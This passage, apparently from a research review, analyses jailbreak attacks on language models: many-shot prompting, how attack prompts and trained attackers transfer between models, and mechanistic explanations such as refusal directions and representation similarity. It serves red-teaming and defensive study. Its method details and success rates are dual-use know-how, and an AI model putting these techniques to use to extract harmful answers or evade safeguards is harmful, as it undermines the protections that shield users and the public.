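In most many-shot experiments, adding shots also makes the prompt longer, so a rise in success could come from either. Kim and colleagues separated the two. They filled the same window of about 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, and tested six open-weight models on 50 harmful requests. Two of the models show a sharp rise near $2^{17}$ tokens, or about 131,000:

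| Shots | Approximate tokens per shot | Approximate total tokens | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64 | 8,000 | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| 128 | 250 | 32,000 | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 128 | 1,000 | 128,000 | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| 512 | 250 | 128,000 | 86.6% | 84.8% |
| 2,048 | 64 | 128,000 | 64.0% | 80.0% |

Results for Qwen2.5 7B fit the researchers' conclusion that length matters more than the number of shots. With 128 shots, the attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 92% depending on the length of the shots. At full length, using sixteen times as many shots lowered the rate. But longer prompts weren't always more dangerous. Llama 3.1 70B was highly vulnerable at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, but hardly vulnerable in between.

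The other four models showed no comparable rise. At full length, Qwen2.5 14B complied at most 14% of the time and Qwen2.5 72B at most 4%, while Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B always refused. The larger model was more vulnerable in the Llama 3.1 family, but the smaller one was more vulnerable in the Qwen family. This doesn't match the simple relation with size that Anil and colleagues found.

Most of these tests also began by telling the model to play a role without its usual limits, which is itself a jailbreak attempt. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary "helpful chatbot" instruction instead, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B stayed at or below 6% with up to 256 medium-length shots, then jumped to 78% at 512. The vulnerability to short prompts therefore apparently depends on the role instruction, but the late rise does not.

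It is less clear that length itself causes the late rise, because 128,000 tokens is also roughly the longest input these models support. They may behave erratically near the end of their context window, whatever its size. Testing models with million-token windows at 128,000 tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

Kim and colleagues go further and argue that the content of the examples hardly matters. Harmless questions and answers, essays and even meaningless filler text sometimes worked as well as harmful examples or better. With the role instruction, a single harmless example raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B from 3% to 83%. But a single example adds only about 250 tokens, so length can hardly explain the increase. Content also still seems to matter, even in the experiment that most strongly supports length as the explanation. At full length, where the sharp rise occurs,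 harmful examples did better than harmless ones in both models that show it: 87% against 71% on Qwen2.5 7B, and 85% against 33% on Llama 3.1 70B.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from another attack, which puts a harmful request first and follows it with a long, harmless text on a related subject. On 80 HarmBench behaviours, this raised the success rate from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Irrelevant filler had much less effect, and the attack weakened when the request came at the end, where it always is in a many-shot prompt. The harmful examples in a many-shot prompt must therefore have an effect beyond adding length, at least on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the many-shot attack succeeded 50% of the time.

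### What can be reconciled

The studies of Llama 3.1 8B disagree most sharply, even though they all attacked the same model:

| Study | Requests | Shots | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | AdvBench | 64 | Llama Guard 3 | 45.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | HarmBench | 64 | Llama Guard 3 | 43.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | HarmBench | 64 | Llama Guard 3 | 63.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, ordinary instruction | 50 requests that models had refused | 1 to 512 | GPT-4o | 0% |

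(Chen and colleagues also give the 63.5% as a result for 32 shots, so the number of shots in that row is uncertain.)

Part of the gap comes from the choice of requests. About a quarter of HarmBench requests concern copyright, and many models comply with these without any attack. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 26% of HarmBench requests with no shots, whereas Kim and colleagues had removed requests that models would answer anyway. The choice of requests can't explain the AdvBench result, because the harmful-answer rate without shots was only 0.6% there.

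Ma and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked, while Kim and colleagues averaged over five separate runs. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 45% success rate over three attempts would mean about 18% per attempt, still well above zero.

The gap more likely comes from the examples. Ma and colleagues generated theirs with uncensored models, and Anil and colleagues used a helpful-only model. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public collections of harmful questions and answers, which developers may well have used in safety training. Kim and colleagues suggest that this difference might explain why they, unlike Anil and colleagues, found no consistent advantage in varied topics. It could also explain the whole gap, but nobody has tested this by running both sets of examples in the same set-up.

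Safety training could also explain why success sometimes falls as shots are added. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, whereas Claude 2.0 had no such training when Anil and colleagues first tested it. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an explicit jailbreak instruction succeeded 93% of the time when followed by two harmful examples, but never when followed by 16 or more. A model trained to recognise many-shot attacks may detect long ones more easily, so extra examples would make the attack less likely to succeed.

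The claims about length and content therefore conflict less than they seem to, because neither result supports a general rule that only one of them matters. Ma and colleagues changed the content of prompts with at most 128 shots, and better examples clearly helped on Llama 3.1 8B. Kim and colleagues found the strongest effect of length at the very end of the context window, and only in two models.

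The basic attack now looks fairly weak against larger commercial models. Chen and colleagues report HarmBench success rates of 10.2% against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro at 32 shots. At 256 shots, the rates were 10.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3. Attacks that used real conversations were far more effective in the same tests. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo succeeded 46.0% of the time and X-Teaming 89.3%.

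## How far attacks carry over to other models

In most experiments so far, researchers tested an attack on the same model they had built it against. An attacker might prefer to develop it on an open-weight model, where queries are cheap and no provider can see them, and then use it on a closed one. Published success rates for this approach range from zero to almost 100%. Much of this spread arises because researchers use "transfer" for three different experiments and count different prompts when they report a rate, though differences between attacks and models also contribute.

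### Three experiments called transfer

Suppose a tester has found a conversation that gets one model, the source model, to explain the vanishing coin. The simplest experiment is a replay, in which the tester sends the same messages, word for word, to a second model. Some testers also paste in the source model's earlier replies, so the second model writes only the last answer.

A tester who has trained an attacker model against the source model can then use it on the second model without changing the attacker's weights. The attacker writes new messages and, if it reads the replies, can adjust to a model it wasn't trained against.

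A tester can also reuse only the method, by running Crescendo again from scratch or training a new attacker, so every message may be different. TROJail's 86.2% average over four targets is a result of this kind, because Xiong and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each one.

A method can work well when rebuilt for each model even though its prompts fail on replay, and the reverse also happens. Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking?*, ran several attacks from scratch on seven models, using 120 harmful questions. They then took the prompts that had succeeded on Vicuna 13B and replayed them on the other six. Two of the attacks were GPTFuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates, and DRA, which disguises a request and has the target reconstruct it. The models are old, so the percentages are history, but the contrast is instructive:

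| Attack | Target | Rebuilt for the target | Replayed from Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Qwen2 7B | 12.5% | 85.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 14.4% |
| GPTFuzzer | GLM-4 9B | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| DRA | Qwen2 7B | 0% | 73.1% |
| DRA | GLM-4 9B | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| DRA | GPT-3.5 | 93.3% | 16.4% |

GPTFuzzer generalized fairly well to Llama 3.1 when it generated new prompts for that model, but its existing prompts did not transfer. On Qwen2, the same attack looks weak with newly generated prompts and very strong with reused ones.

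The two columns aren't directly comparable because the replay left out every prompt that had failed on Vicuna. However, this can't explain the Qwen2 results. GPTFuzzer's replay percentages correspond to 65 successes out of 76 prompts on Qwen2 and 69 out of 76 on GLM-4. Even if the prompts for all the other questions had failed, 65 successes out of 120 would be 54%, more than four times the rate for the rebuilt attack. DRA's 0% is even harder to explain, because DRA had already produced prompts that break Qwen2. Something in the direct runs, perhaps the search procedure or the judge that guided it, seems to have failed before the target's resistance was tested.

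### Strings, sentences and fixed questions

Zheng and colleagues also replayed prompts from two white-box attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the source model's gradients to find a usually nonsensical string of characters that makes a compliant answer more likely. GCG's prompts transferred poorly to most targets. AutoDAN's did too, but they did better on closed models, especially ChatGPT. The paper's own attack, REDA, uses ordinary language to present the harmful request as a defensive exercise. Its replayed prompts succeeded 96.2% of the time on average.

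Readable prompts thus have an uneven advantage, as the table shows. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar comparison between GCG and PAIR, whose prompts are in plain English. With Vicuna as the source, PAIR's prompts transferred better than GCG's to every target except GPT-3.5.

An attacker can also write messages without any source model. Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks*, did this with their Contextual Interaction Attack. For each of 50 AdvBench behaviours, a language model wrote two harmless-looking preliminary questions, to be followed by the harmful one. Each target then received the same questions and answered them itself. People judged the final answers:

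| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 96% |
| Vicuna | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% |
| Claude 2 | 12% |

The paper reports most of these numbers twice, once as ordinary success rates and once as transfer rates. The two rates are the same because the attack has no source model. This makes the experiment a clean test of how widely one set of questions works. The questions worked on most of the models of early 2024, but not on Claude 2.

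Cheng and colleagues compare these results with those for prompts built against Vicuna and replayed on GPT-4, where PAIR succeeded 6% of the time and GCG 4%. PAIR had succeeded 62% of the time when run directly against GPT-4. The comparison is a little unfair to PAIR, because a prompt refined against Vicuna only has to work on Vicuna, one of the easiest targets available. PAIR prompts built against GPT-4 transferred better, succeeding 42% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 12% for those built against Vicuna.

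In a smaller test with 15 harmful requests, the researchers put the preliminary questions to Mixtral, pasted the questions and Mixtral's answers into a prompt for Llama 2 13B, and then added the harmful request. This succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the ordinary attack, in which Llama 2 wrote its own answers. The researchers suggest that a model with weaker safeguards may supply a better context than the target itself would, but the difference amounts to less than one request.

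### Which prompts count

Many replay tests use only prompts that worked on the source model. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts, each asking for the secret of a different magic trick, and tries them all on model A and model B:

| | Works on B | Fails on B |
|---|---|---|
| Works on A | 15 | 5 |
| Fails on A | 3 | 77 |

A paper that replays only A's successes will report a transfer rate of $15/20 = 75\%$. One that replays everything will report $18/100 = 18\%$, and one that counts prompts which work on both models will report $15/100 = 15\%$. The first figure is the conditional probability

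$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)},$$

which can be high even when both models resist nearly everything.

All three figures are sensible measures. The 75% matters to an attacker who can filter prompts privately on A before sending any to B. But that attacker still gets only 15 of the 100 secrets, and the high rate doesn't help if they want the vanishing coin and it isn't among them. None of the figures measures how much the prompts contributed. If B would explain 12 of those 15 tricks when asked outright, the prompts made a difference on at most three.

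The effect can be just as large in real data. Feng and colleagues, who developed the trained attacker SEMA, report both kinds of rate for the same attacks on HarmBench:

| Attack | Success on Qwen2.5 3B | Success on GPT-4.1 mini | Success on GPT-4.1 mini among prompts that worked on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 7.7% | 11.5% | 75.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 17.6% | 19.5% | 67.9% |
| Crescendo | 40.9% | 47.8% | 76.9% |
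| ADV-LLM | 66.7% | 29.6% | 34.0% |
| SEMA | 74.5% | 79.8% | 88.6% |

ActorAttack transfers about as well as Crescendo by the measure in the last column, but Crescendo is four times as effective by the measure in the column before it. ActorAttack's 75% represents only nine successes, because the attack worked on only about 12 behaviours on Qwen. ADV-LLM, which generates adversarial suffixes, shows the opposite pattern, and the success of one of its prompts on Qwen is a very weak predictor of success on GPT-4.1 mini.

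The labels "source" and "target" are also slightly misleading here, because ActorAttack, Chain of Attack and Crescendo had generated their messages using responses from the target, GPT-4.1 mini. Feng and colleagues then filtered the prompts on Qwen, the source, and sent the remaining ones back to GPT-4.1 mini. They point out this advantage themselves, since SEMA did better without it.

#### A harder source gives a better-looking sample

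The transfer rate depends on which model is used to filter the prompts, because filtering on a robust model leaves a different set from filtering on a weak one. Suppose someone tries the same 100 prompts on both models. Ten work on the robust model, and 40, including those ten, work on the weak one. The transfer rate from the robust model to the weak one is then 100%, while the rate in the other direction is ten out of 40, or 25%.

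*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections that divert a web agent from its task, which is a different problem from getting a chat model to answer a harmful request. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The paper concludes that an attacker could develop attacks on the strongest agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. That is probably right for injections that succeed against the strongest agent, but the transfer rate is high partly because so few do.

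Prompts chosen for their success on several models also transfer better to others. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) wanted a fixed set of prompts for comparing models. They ran published attacks on four small open-weight models, pooled the resulting prompts and tried various ways of picking 500. Averaged over ten other models, a random 500 succeeded 53.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the 500 that had broken the most of the original four. For multi-turn attacks, the rates were 46.0% and 77.5%.

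In the single-turn test, this large gain barely increased the range of harmful requests that worked. On an average model, the random set got at least one harmful answer for 66.7% of the 200 requests, and the selected set for 66.9%. Selection had mostly replaced prompts for hard requests with more prompts for easy ones. When the researchers instead chose the best prompts for each request in turn, success per prompt fell to 73.3%, but the share of requests with at least one success rose to 85.4%. With the multi-turn sets, simple selection by success was enough to raise this share from 59.5% to 76.1%.

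The multi-turn prompts included the development models' replies, so the other models received finished transcripts. In a test with one of the attacks, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues found that transcripts containing other models' replies worked about as well on a model as transcripts containing its own. Leaving the Llama family out of the development set also barely changed the rate for Llama 3.1 70B, which went from 93.8% to 93.6%.

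### Replays on newer models

Results of replay tests from 2026 still vary widely. *JailBound* (2026) optimised its attacks on Qwen2.5 14B and sent all of them unchanged to other models. They succeeded in 20.8% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are far below the 90% or more reported in some other papers, but they would still be useful to an attacker who needs only one success among several prompts. The closed models were already a year or more old when the paper appeared in November.

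*ICON* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 97.1% across eight models for a multi-turn attack that matches the setting of a conversation to the kind of harmful request. The attack rewrites its final prompt when a target resists, and switches to another setting if that fails, so the rate is for an attack adapted to each target. It can't be compared with JailBound's replay rates, and it doesn't show how well ICON's finished conversations would work on a second model.

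The direction of a replay can matter too. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) replayed altered versions of questions from CommonsenseQA, a question-answering benchmark. The success rate was 91% from Qwen2.5-Max to DeepSeek R1 and 90% in the other direction, but only 40% from Qwen2.5-Max to OpenAI's o4-mini. Queries built for o4-mini succeeded more often on Qwen. The paper attributes this asymmetry to stronger safety training at OpenAI. It may also be a selection effect, since o4-mini is harder to attack and the queries that succeed against it may be stronger.

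### Trained attackers on unseen targets

A trained attacker that reads replies should work on a new target more easily than a fixed prompt does. Xiong and colleagues tested this by running each of their four TROJail attackers on all four models. The table shows their results averaged over three benchmarks. An attack counts as successful if any of three attempts works. Bold figures are for the model the attacker trained against.

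| Trained against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | **80.6%** | 87.5% | 71.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.5% | **92.3%** | 67.6% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.3% | 92.1% | **77.8%** | 95.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% | 85.3% | 40.2% | **94.3%** |

The TROJail attacker with the highest score on its own target succeeded only about 40% of the time on Llama and Gemma. The bold figures alone would suggest that TROJail works nearly everywhere, because they show only attacks that researchers rebuilt for each model. On the two easier targets, attackers trained against other models lost little, and the one trained against Gemma did slightly better on Mistral than the one trained against Mistral.

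Xiong and colleagues conclude that training against a more robust model produces an attacker that transfers better. Attackers trained against the two more robust models, Gemma and Llama, averaged 84.6% and 82.2% success on unseen targets, while those trained against Qwen and Mistral averaged 72.9% and 55.9%. They attribute this to resistant models forcing the attacker to learn more general strategies.

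These averages exaggerate the effect because each one leaves out the attacker's own training target. The average for the attacker trained against Gemma excludes Gemma, a hard target, while the average for the one trained against Mistral includes both hard targets and excludes Mistral, the easiest. Comparing two attackers only on targets that neither trained against removes this bias. The Gemma-trained attacker then leads the Mistral-trained one by about 79% to 64%, roughly half the original gap. The Llama-trained attacker no longer leads the Qwen-trained one, as both succeed about 80% of the time on Gemma and Mistral together.

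Training against the easiest model to attack produced a clearly worse attacker, and training against Gemma produced the best one overall, but the training target's robustness doesn't reliably predict how the attackers in between rank. With only four training targets, it is also hard to separate the effect of a model's robustness from the effects of its other traits.

SEMA generates its attacks without using the target's replies. Feng and colleagues trained it against Llama 3.1 8B, where it succeeded on 70.6% of HarmBench behaviours with one attempt, and it did better on two models it had not been trained against, Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-4.1 mini. Evidently, an attack does not need to adapt to replies in order to transfer. A resistant target can still cut the success rate nearly in half, as a version of SEMA with a different starting model reached only 39.0% against gpt-oss-20b.

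### Where transfer fails

Much of the early concern about transfer came from GCG. If its prompts worked on every model, anyone with a modest computer could attack every chatbot. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites the original results, in which prompts built on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, worked on GPT-3.5 more than 85% of the time and on GPT-4 and Claude 1 more than 45% of the time.

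Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that idea on 13 open-weight models. They used GCG to optimise three strings, or triggers, on each of the three groups of source models used in the original work. They subtracted the success rate without the trigger from the rate with it, so a model that would have answered anyway added nothing to the score.

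Some triggers transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco 7B. The average gain on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B was zero. Developers had trained all three to prefer safe answers, using human feedback or a related method, whereas the more vulnerable models had learned to refuse mainly by imitating examples. Triggers did not transfer reliably even between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, in either direction.

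Some of these results reflect a weak attack rather than a failure to transfer. Triggers optimised on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three optimised on both Llama 2 models together got no harmful answers from either. A trigger that fails on the model it was optimised on provides little evidence about transfer. The zeros for triggers from Vicuna and Guanaco are better evidence about it.

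Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They argue that GCG fails to find transferable triggers in most runs, and that a trigger from one group of source models fails on most other models, but they don't claim that transferable triggers can't exist. In the abstract of the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they call triggers "not consistently transferable", which describes the results better than the original title did. The finding concerns optimised strings, so it doesn't conflict with the higher rates for readable conversations.

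Transfer fails more completely for images. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used gradients to adjust an image until a model that takes both pictures and text gave harmful answers to many different requests. This worked on every model they attacked, but the resulting images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision component or a language model with the one attacked. An image optimised against eight models at once broke all eight but none outside the group.

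In these tests, image attacks transferred only between near-copies of the same model. Four models started from identical weights and differed only in whether they had received extra training data. An image built on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built for. Further training of the same model also weakened the effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, only slightly above the roughly 30% without an attack.

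Attacking eight closely related models together produced images that worked almost perfectly on a ninth related model, unless the ninth had gone through an additional training stage. An outsider is unlikely to have eight models closely related to a closed commercial one. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that similarity between models also helps predict transfer, as does the jailbreak's strength on its source model.

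Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not shown transferable image attacks to be impossible, and *FORCE* (2025) and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) continue to pursue them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests why the problem may be hard. In ordinary image classifiers, small changes to the raw picture carried over to other classifiers, but direct changes to a model's internal activations hardly did. A vision-language model converts a picture into internal activations before its language model reads it, so an optimised image may behave more like a change to activations, whereas a sentence reaches every model as the same words.

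## Why the same attack works on different models

Some sets of questions work on nearly every model, while some optimised images work only on near-copies of the model they were built for. An explanation of transfer has to cover both. Researchers have suggested that models learn from examples in the same way, that they represent text similarly, that similar mechanisms produce their refusals, and that their safety training leaves the same gaps. These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for each comes from different attacks.

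### A common way of learning from examples

A many-shot prompt isn't fitted to any particular model. Anil and colleagues tested such prompts on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, using the yes-or-no personality questions. About 128 shots were enough to make all five give the harmful answers. The models came from four developers and differed greatly in size, so their similar responses suggest a common cause.

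In-context learning is the obvious possible explanation for why many-shot jailbreaking works on different models. With enough shots, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer followed a power law in every model, as did that of the correct answers on six harmless tests of general knowledge, logic and common sense. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack relies on the same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples in the prompt. If so, it transfers because every useful language model has this ability, and a developer could hardly remove the weakness without damaging the ability.

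The researchers also looked for power laws in simplified models of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. These models were based on induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. If "Answer:" has been followed by "Yes" a hundred times, an induction head will make "Yes" a more likely prediction the next time. Two different mechanisms of this kind produced power laws like the measured ones, but the researchers did not test whether real models use either.

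This evidence is suggestive, but none of it comes from a causal test. Power laws also describe repeated jailbreak attempts, even though those attempts give the model no examples to learn from. A causal test would disable the induction heads in several models and check whether harmful examples lose their effect along with harmless ones.

In-context learning also can't explain why the attack fails on some models. GPT-4o learns well from examples, yet Chen and colleagues found that a basic many-shot attack worked on it only about 10% of the time. In-context learning may be necessary for the attack, but some other factor must determine which models it works on.

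### Similar representations

Angell and colleagues tested an explanation that could apply to any prompt. They reasoned that if two models represent the same text in similar ways, a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model's representation should exploit a similar flaw in the other's.

They took 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Each model received the same 10,329 adversarial inputs, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, and answered each input ten times. A judge scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For scores $s_1, \ldots, s_{10}$, the researchers defined

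$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j s_j.$$

If a model refuses nine times and complies fully once, the input has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. The researchers used strength on the source model to predict success on the target. This matches the situation of an attacker who can search privately for a reliable prompt and then needs it to work only once, though the success measure also gives the prompt ten tries on the target.

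To measure representation similarity, they gave every model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal activations at the end of each one, about 80% of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they then found the 100 others with the closest activations. One model might place a question about card tricks among other questions about magic, and another might place it among questions about gambling. If $G$ and $G'$ are the complete sets of neighbour links in two models, their similarity is

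$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

If two models share $s$ of the 100 neighbours for a typical instruction, their lists together contain $200 - s$ distinct instructions, so $m = s/(200-s)$. A similarity of 0.28 means about 44 shared neighbours, and 0.42 means about 59. Since the instructions were harmless, the measure doesn't simply record whether two models refuse the same things.

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input that worked on the target model was stronger on the source model than a randomly chosen one that failed on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. They counted an input as working if its success score was at least 0.5, and averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer.

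The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one tended to predict its success on the other. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC for this prediction, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so similarity can't be the only reason attacks transfer. The relationship between similarity and prediction was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The sample is smaller than the figure of 380 pairs suggests, because it counts each combination of models twice, once in each direction. Averaging the two directions leaves 190. Only six of the models have 14 billion parameters or more, so the tighter relationship rests on 15 combinations, three of which pair one 70-billion-parameter Llama model with another. Models in the same family also tend to share training data and safety methods, either of which could produce both similar representations and similar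 weaknesses. The researchers chose the 80% point because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

AUROC measures how well an input's strength on the source predicts whether it succeeds on the target, not how many inputs succeed. If only 50 of the 10,329 inputs succeed on the target, and they are the 50 strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 even though almost every input failed.

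#### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues then increased the similarity between models through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Each student learned from a teacher in another model family, using only the teacher's answers to harmless requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 between Gemma 2 27B (teacher) and Qwen2.5 14B (student), and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

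After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. This held for both the fixed collection of inputs and new strings optimised against the student. The student was not trained on the teacher's answers to harmful requests, so it can't have copied the teacher's safety behaviour directly. This is good causal evidence that training one model to handle ordinary requests as another does can increase transfer from the first to the second.

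The distillation result is weaker evidence that similar representations cause transfer, because distillation also changes how the student writes and which instructions it follows well. Transfer also didn't closely track representational similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at a single layer.

There may also be a selection effect. The test used only inputs that were strong on the student, and that group changed as the student was trained. If training made the student harder to jailbreak, the inputs that still passed would be a more select group and might transfer better for that reason alone. Training a second student on harmless answers from an unrelated model would help settle this.

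#### Similarity that predicts the opposite

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) also compared similarity with transfer, using strings optimised by GCG. Its main measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares models on the whole pattern of similarities among a set of inputs, whereas Angell and colleagues looked only at nearest neighbours. Within model families, the rank correlation between CKA and the success rate of transferred attacks was +0.91. Across families it was −0.34, so attacks tended to transfer less between more similar models. The correlations for three other similarity measures also changed from positive within families to negative across them.

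The findings may conflict largely because the groups measured different outcomes. A success rate depends heavily on how easy the target is to break, while AUROC depends only on whether the inputs that work on the target are the ones that were strong on the source. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports that GCG strings built on Llama 2 7B succeeded 1.4% of the time on Llama 2 13B but 96.1% of the time on a Mistral model. The judge checked only for refusal phrases, which probably inflates the higher figure, but the more closely related model was still harder to break. Differences in robustness between model families could easily hide an effect of similarity.

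Wertheizer and colleagues also ran the reverse of the distillation experiment. They trained five models so that their representations of harmful prompts moved away from those of another model. Attacks transferred from other models then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time, down from 36% for Mistral 7B.

The result fits the similarity account, but the training also pushed each model towards its own internal pattern for refusal, which should block attacks from any source. Moving the representations apart without that extra push also cut attack success to near zero, but at the strength required it damaged answers to harmless requests too, and a model that writes gibberish can't give usable harmful instructions. Attacks optimised directly on the defended models, which involve no transfer, also became less effective in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. A general increase in refusals could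 explain most of these results.

### Same text, different internals

Two models can give the same outputs even if their internal activations differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves this for a simple network that turns an input $x$ into activations $\phi(x)$ and then into an output $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network uses the activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the output weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The rotation cancels out, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input changes both outputs equally.

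A change $\delta$ made directly to the activations shifts the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the size of the strongest such attack's effect on the second network averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and the effect on the second network is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

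The same study found this pattern in real language models using "soft prompts", which are optimised sequences of numbers fed into a model in place of words. These prompts almost never worked on independently developed models but often worked on other versions of the same Llama model, fine-tuned on different data. The average cosine similarity of activations was above 0.9 between those versions and below 0.05 between independent models.

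A text attack can therefore transfer between models whose activations don't match. Angell and colleagues' measure allows for this, because rotating a model's activations doesn't change which ones are neighbours. But the proof also raises the possibility that attacks transfer because models behave similarly, and that similar representations may be only a by-product. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) predicts a system's vulnerability from how closely its answers resemble those of other systems. This requires no access to internals, so it can include closed models. Comparing the two kinds of similarity on the same attacks would show which predicts transfer better.

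Finding the same information inside two models doesn't show that either one uses it. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) cites work by Usama and Chang in which information shared across models could be read from each model's activations but had little influence on its predictions.

### Directions for refusal

Some researchers have looked for the specific part of a representation that jailbreaks act on. The usual starting point is the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts:

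$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from a model's activations largely stops the model from refusing, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. If many models have such a direction, an attack could transfer by moving each model's activations away from that model's refusal direction.

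Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2024) asked whether different jailbreaks have something in common inside one model. They tested 25 types on four open-weight models and kept the types that worked well. For each type, they averaged the changes it caused in the model's activations to get a "jailbreak vector". They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it answered successful attacks of every type.

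Subtracting one attack type's vector blocked most attacks of the other types. Depending on the vector and the model, 0–14% of the previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 57–71% after subtracting a random vector of the same size. Even a vector derived from GCG's meaningless strings blocked readable attacks. Adding jailbreak vectors made models answer requests they had refused.

This is strong evidence of a common component, though the method partly guarantees one. Each vector is the difference between a disguised harmful request and a plain one, so subtracting it moves the model back towards the state a plain request produces, and the model usually refuses plain requests. The study also tested whether jailbreaks work by making the model represent a request as less harmful. Most did reduce the model's internal signal of harmfulness, but those that reduced it most were not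 the most successful. Each vector was tested on the model it came from, so the results help explain why different attacks work on the same model, but are weaker evidence about why an attack transfers between models.

For *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues optimised 10,000 GCG strings on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every string on the requests it wasn't built for. In three models, the best predictor of success was how far a string pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. In the fourth, Vicuna, how strongly the request itself activated that direction mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests was a weak predictor.

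They then tested transfer between two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. For strings built on Llama and tried on Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, with the other features at their averages. No feature had a significant effect in the opposite direction, probably because so few strings worked, which means the evidence on transfer between models comes only from the Llama-to-Qwen test.

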